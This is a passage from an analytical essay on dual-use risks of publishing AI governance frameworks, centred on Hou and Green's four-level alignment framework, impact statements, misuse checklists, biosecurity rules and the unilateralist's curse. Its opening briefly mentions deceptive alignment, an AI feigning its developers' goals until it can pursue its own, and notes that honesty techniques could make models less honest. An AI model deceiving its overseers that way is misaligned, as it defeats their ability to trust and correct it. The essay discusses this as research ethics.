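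In response to item 10, the devil's advocate question, Zou and colleagues write that people may become less worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. Developers or countries may then race more intensely. Zou and colleagues do not rebut this point, whereas Hou and Green describe a danger and immediately argue that things are already nearly that bad.

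The danger of racing comes from well-meaning people who relax too soon. Hou and Green overlook this danger, although a ministry that has worked through all four levels of their framework might feel readier to deploy a system than it should. Zou and colleagues overlook malicious users in their answer, yet they write under item 15 that they can "influence whether or not an AI lies". Anyone who can make a model more honest can presumably also make it less honest.

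The tick boxes add little information. Authors tick item 14 if their safety gains accompany, or result from, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI. Hou and Green ticked it, and Zou and colleagues did not. Hou and Green may have meant the study of AI, since they deny elsewhere that their framework does much for capabilities, but ticking a box doesn't let them say so. Neither team estimates how likely its work is to cause harm or says what finding would change its mind, and the form has no questions about these.

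### What self-assessment produces

In 2020 NeurIPS, the conference at which Hou and Green presented their paper, required every paper to include a self-assessment of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theoretical papers but only 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning, the category closest to a governance framework.

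Authors preferred to discuss benefits. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, because an author can describe a medical benefit without using any such word. Authors seldom referred to deliberate misuse as "malicious". The word appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it, though some authors may have written "misuse" or "abuse" instead.

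In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one. They had little reason to spend longer, because the statement did not have to meet any quality standard. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist question about negative impacts.

*That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists, who generally thought it was important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of any formal process and an academic culture that puts fast progress and publication first.

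The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still required impact statements in 2026, but where the consequences are well established, its guidance lets authors copy a stock statement that their work may have many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which comments on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases.

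Ball and Hackemann, who published *Position* at the same conference, object that the stock statement discourages critical reflection. They also cite the NeurIPS study as evidence that most authors engaged superficially. Ashurst and colleagues, however, credit most authors with some engagement and think that one year with little guidance is too short a trial.

By these standards, Hou and Green did well. Their written answers come to about a thousand words, six times the NeurIPS average, and include a serious objection to their own work. The workshop's prize money may have helped, since Ashurst and colleagues found that authors in 2020 lacked such incentives. But a prize for safety research rewards effort more than impartiality, because a team that hopes to win has a reason to conclude that its work is safe.

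### A checklist for misuse

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) wrote a shorter form that covers only deliberate misuse. They first surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Only 48 of 256 participants gave complete responses, nearly all of them from Europe and North America, and people already interested in misuse were more likely to finish. In the survey, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work.

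Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own research tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Work on ethics averaged 4.1, second only to NLP applications at 4.3 and above text generation at 3.8. The harms they listed for ethics research included ethics washing, the use of ethical language to make harmful work look responsible. Some of these averages come from as few as three answers, so the ranking is shaky, but it suggests that some specialists think ethics research can be misused, just as tools can.

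The checklist has eight questions. Hou and Green did not complete it, but their paper suggests how they might have answered:

| Question, in short | Likely answer for the four levels |
|---|---|
| **Did you outline the intended use?** | Yes |
| **Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?** | Possibly; surveillance is on their list of further topics for the framework |
| **Could it have a military application?** | They do not discuss this |
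| **Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group?** | Yes; they cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar |
| **Could someone use it to manipulate people?** | Yes; they worry about people who sow discord |
| **Did you use available resources to limit misuse?** | In part; they completed an X-risk sheet |
| **Did your institution train you in potential misuse?** | They do not say, though Green works at an ethics centre |
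| **Did an ethics board review it for dual use and approve it?** | They do not say |

The questions about harm don't distinguish well between frameworks, because almost any account of how a society works could help somebody manipulate people. Answering yes doesn't show whether the help is large or trivial. Kaffee and colleagues also left ethics washing off the list because it applies to only some areas of research, but governance is one of the areas where it matters most.

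Another difficulty is that their definition of harm covers violence but not "sanction", which they describe as violence that people in power see as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its rules. Taken literally, this could exclude the jailing of critics under a properly enacted censorship law, although the question about oppression would presumably cover this.

The question about an ethics board is the most useful addition because it brings in somebody other than the author. But most boards protect human subjects, and a conceptual paper has none. Kaffee and colleagues describe a proposed alternative, an Ethics and Society Review board that examines a project's effects on society when researchers submit the proposal. Such a board could have considered the four levels before Hou and Green had a finished paper to defend.

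### Rules for research of concern

Biologists have worked under stricter rules. In the United States, dual-use research of concern roughly means research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In 2007 a federal advisory board listed seven kinds of experiment needing special care, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit. The best-known dispute began when scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals. Restrictions on publishing the results lasted a few months and ended after the scientists revised their work.

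Some ethicists want to extend this approach to large language models. They would have developers test models for deliberate abuse, invite independent testers to look for accidental harm, improve the training data, and mark machine-written text so that software can recognize it. None of this applies to a framework, which has no model, training data or output. They also propose rules for sharing responsibility among everyone from the developer to the final user, and these rules do apply to frameworks. If a ministry copies a framework and removes its safeguards, the legislators who pass the altered version bear more of the blame than the author does, but the author may still have a duty to the public to object promptly.

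The words "directly divert" matter most here. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, the philosopher Martin Hähnel (2024) distinguishes goods that pose a direct danger, such as nuclear materials, from those that pose an indirect one. He puts scientific publications in the indirect group because they do harm only if something else goes wrong, such as reviewers being careless or malicious readers applying the results. Nearly every framework would therefore pass a rule aimed at direct diversion. NetzDG would have passed too, although Russian legislators quickly copied it.

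The American rules also depend heavily on the government's power as a funder. Leading AI developers rely mostly on private money, and a scholar can write a framework without a grant, so journals, conferences or employers would have to enforce any similar rules for frameworks.

Weighing benefits against dangers can also tempt authors to claim a benefit only after the work is done. In 2005, scientists who had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus added a statement late in revision that their fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Hou and Green likewise presented their framework first and, a few months later, explained how it reduces existential risk. A late explanation may be true, but it cannot show that concern about the risk shaped the work.

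### Six questions for a framework

None of these forms fits a framework well, but together with the earlier cases they suggest six questions:

1. What would each group of readers learn that it does not already know?
2. Which readers could act on it, and what would they need?
3. How severe would the harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
4. Does the benefit depend on people adopting the framework?
5. Could somebody use the text to justify harm without learning anything from it?
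6. What evidence would change the verdict?

Hähnel would also include in any answer who pursues the malicious interest and at whose expense. Specifying both keeps an author from treating "bad actors" as a single group, as Hou and Green tend to do.

Hou and Green cite one case to show what malicious readers already know, but none to show what well-meaning readers don't know. A better account of what is new to readers would consider specific groups separately, such as an established intelligence service, a new propaganda office or the safety team at a social media company. Nobody has measured what any of these groups knew beforehand.

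Hou and Green hope to help developers understand how an AI system should operate in the world. A developer can act on that understanding only as far as an employer allows. A government has more freedom because it can compel companies by law, even if it has no engineers who can build a model. An ordinary user can do little except complain or stop using the system. Hou and Green describe links between levels, but not what a person at each level could do now or what they would have to give up to do it. Without that, it is hard to say whether reformers or manipulators are better placed to use the framework.

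Hou and Green describe the alignment problem as a continuous spectrum from content moderation to AGI. The harms along it differ in severity and reversibility, so one answer cannot cover them all. A parliament can repeal a bad speech law, as Malaysia's did, although repeal does not restore the years a prisoner has lost. If someone steered an AGI towards a terrible goal, there might never be a chance to correct it. This more severe harm is also more speculative, and Hou and Green do not estimate how much their framework would contribute to it.

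Under item 3, they write that if people ignore the paper's ideas, solutions to the alignment problem will probably be less effective. The benefit therefore depends on readers changing what they do, and sometimes on their acting together, since a company that gives up engagement ranking on its own may lose users to a rival. Misuse, however, needs only one capable reader. The paper's award shows that the workshop's judges valued it, but evidence of uptake would be a company that changed a product or a regulator that used the levels to find a gap in the law.

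**Legitimacy.** The already-known reply doesn't address this question, and two passages could help a censor. In the main text, Hou and Green list "subversion of governments" beside extremism and conspiracy theories as socially destructive content that could cause global problems. China's safety requirements for chatbots begin with incitement to subvert state power. Under item 3, Hou and Green write that alignment "has to be consistent from top to bottom", which an official could quote in defence of political conformity. They plainly do not mean this, since the same answer warns about oppressive autocracies, but an official could leave that warning out. A workshop paper by two scholars has far less authority than a German statute, so the danger is probably small, though a citation in a government's explanatory note would show otherwise.

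A small experiment could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could ask volunteers with no relevant experience to plan, on paper only, how to turn an invented platform against an invented minority, and ask civil servants to plan how to protect that minority. Half of each group would read the framework's four levels first, and judges who did not know which half would rate the plans. If the framework improved the protective plans much more than the hostile ones, the result would support Hou and Green's argument. If it improved the hostile plans more, they would have reason to change the worked example. The experiment could not test the framework's effect on experienced manipulators or on a future AGI.

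On the present evidence, Hou and Green were probably right to publish. The best reason is that the four levels are too general to save a hostile planner much work, though this also means they save a reformer little work. Hou and Green give a different reason, that hostile planners already know everything in the paper.

### Ways to publish

Full publication lets anyone criticize a framework, including the people it would govern, who may notice a misuse that the author missed. The main drawback is that the author cannot take it back once readers have copies. The harm from waiting a month to consult critics is minor by comparison, unless a legislature is about to vote.

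An author can also leave out details. This makes sense for a list of systems that a regulator fails to monitor, but much less for Hou and Green's paper, where the most hazardous passage is also the diagnosis that reformers need. Readers can't check a conclusion if the author has hidden the grounds for it, and an adversary may even infer from an obvious gap where to look.

A better choice for many frameworks is to add conditions that a bad copy would visibly lack. Critics of the 2017 Russian proposal, for example, could point out that it omitted NetzDG's extra week for unclear cases. Hou and Green could have written that the national and individual levels count as aligned only where people can publicly reject the government's values and vote it out of office. Anyone who cited the four levels to defend one-party rule would then have to delete that condition, and journalists could print the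 two versions side by side.

Conditions also make a framework longer and more controversial, and a country that lacks the institutions they require may ignore the whole framework, including the parts that would have helped. A government can also copy the wording and appoint obedient judges to apply it. So conditions do little to stop a determined government, but they make it harder for that government to claim the author's support.

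The most cautious choice is to share a framework privately with people who can use it well. Kaffee and colleagues observe that limiting access to research can obstruct legitimate uses. In governance, it also prevents people from objecting to rules they are not allowed to read. The people given access are also likely to resemble the framework's author. Of the NeurIPS papers from 2020, 67% had at least one author affiliated with a North American institution, compared with 0.2% for Africa. Reviewers drawn from the same few places could easily miss how a government elsewhere would use a framework. If the framework leaks, attackers may have the text while most defenders still do not.

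### When several people can publish

Private sharing also fails if someone else has the same idea and publishes it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them approves, so the decision falls to the most optimistic person, whose judgment is likely to be too optimistic even if everyone means well.

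Suppose that publishing a certain framework would do net harm, and that each of $N$ groups able to publish it has an independent chance $q$ of wrongly believing that it would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 10%, a single group publishes by mistake 10% of the time. With five equally careful groups, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. If the five groups agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall below 1%. Real groups read the same literature and talk to one another, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and voting would help less than this.

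Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own. They can discuss the decision with the others, follow a vote, or defer to an institution that represents them all. With a similar aim, Shevlane and Dafoe advise choosing the policy one would want for the whole field.

If any one reviewer can veto publication, a board may block frameworks that would do good. With five reviewers, each with an independent 10% chance of being too cautious, the chance of blocking such a framework is 41%. A review board should therefore require several objections before it blocks a framework, especially if the people harmed by withholding it have no seat on the board.

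An author also has to find out why others have not published the same idea. Their silence is a good reason to hesitate if they considered the idea and judged it too dangerous, but not if they never thought of it or were busy. Hou and Green believed that Max Tegmark, whose podcast interview they cite, had not yet published his similar framework. They could have asked him whether he was being cautious or had not got round to it.
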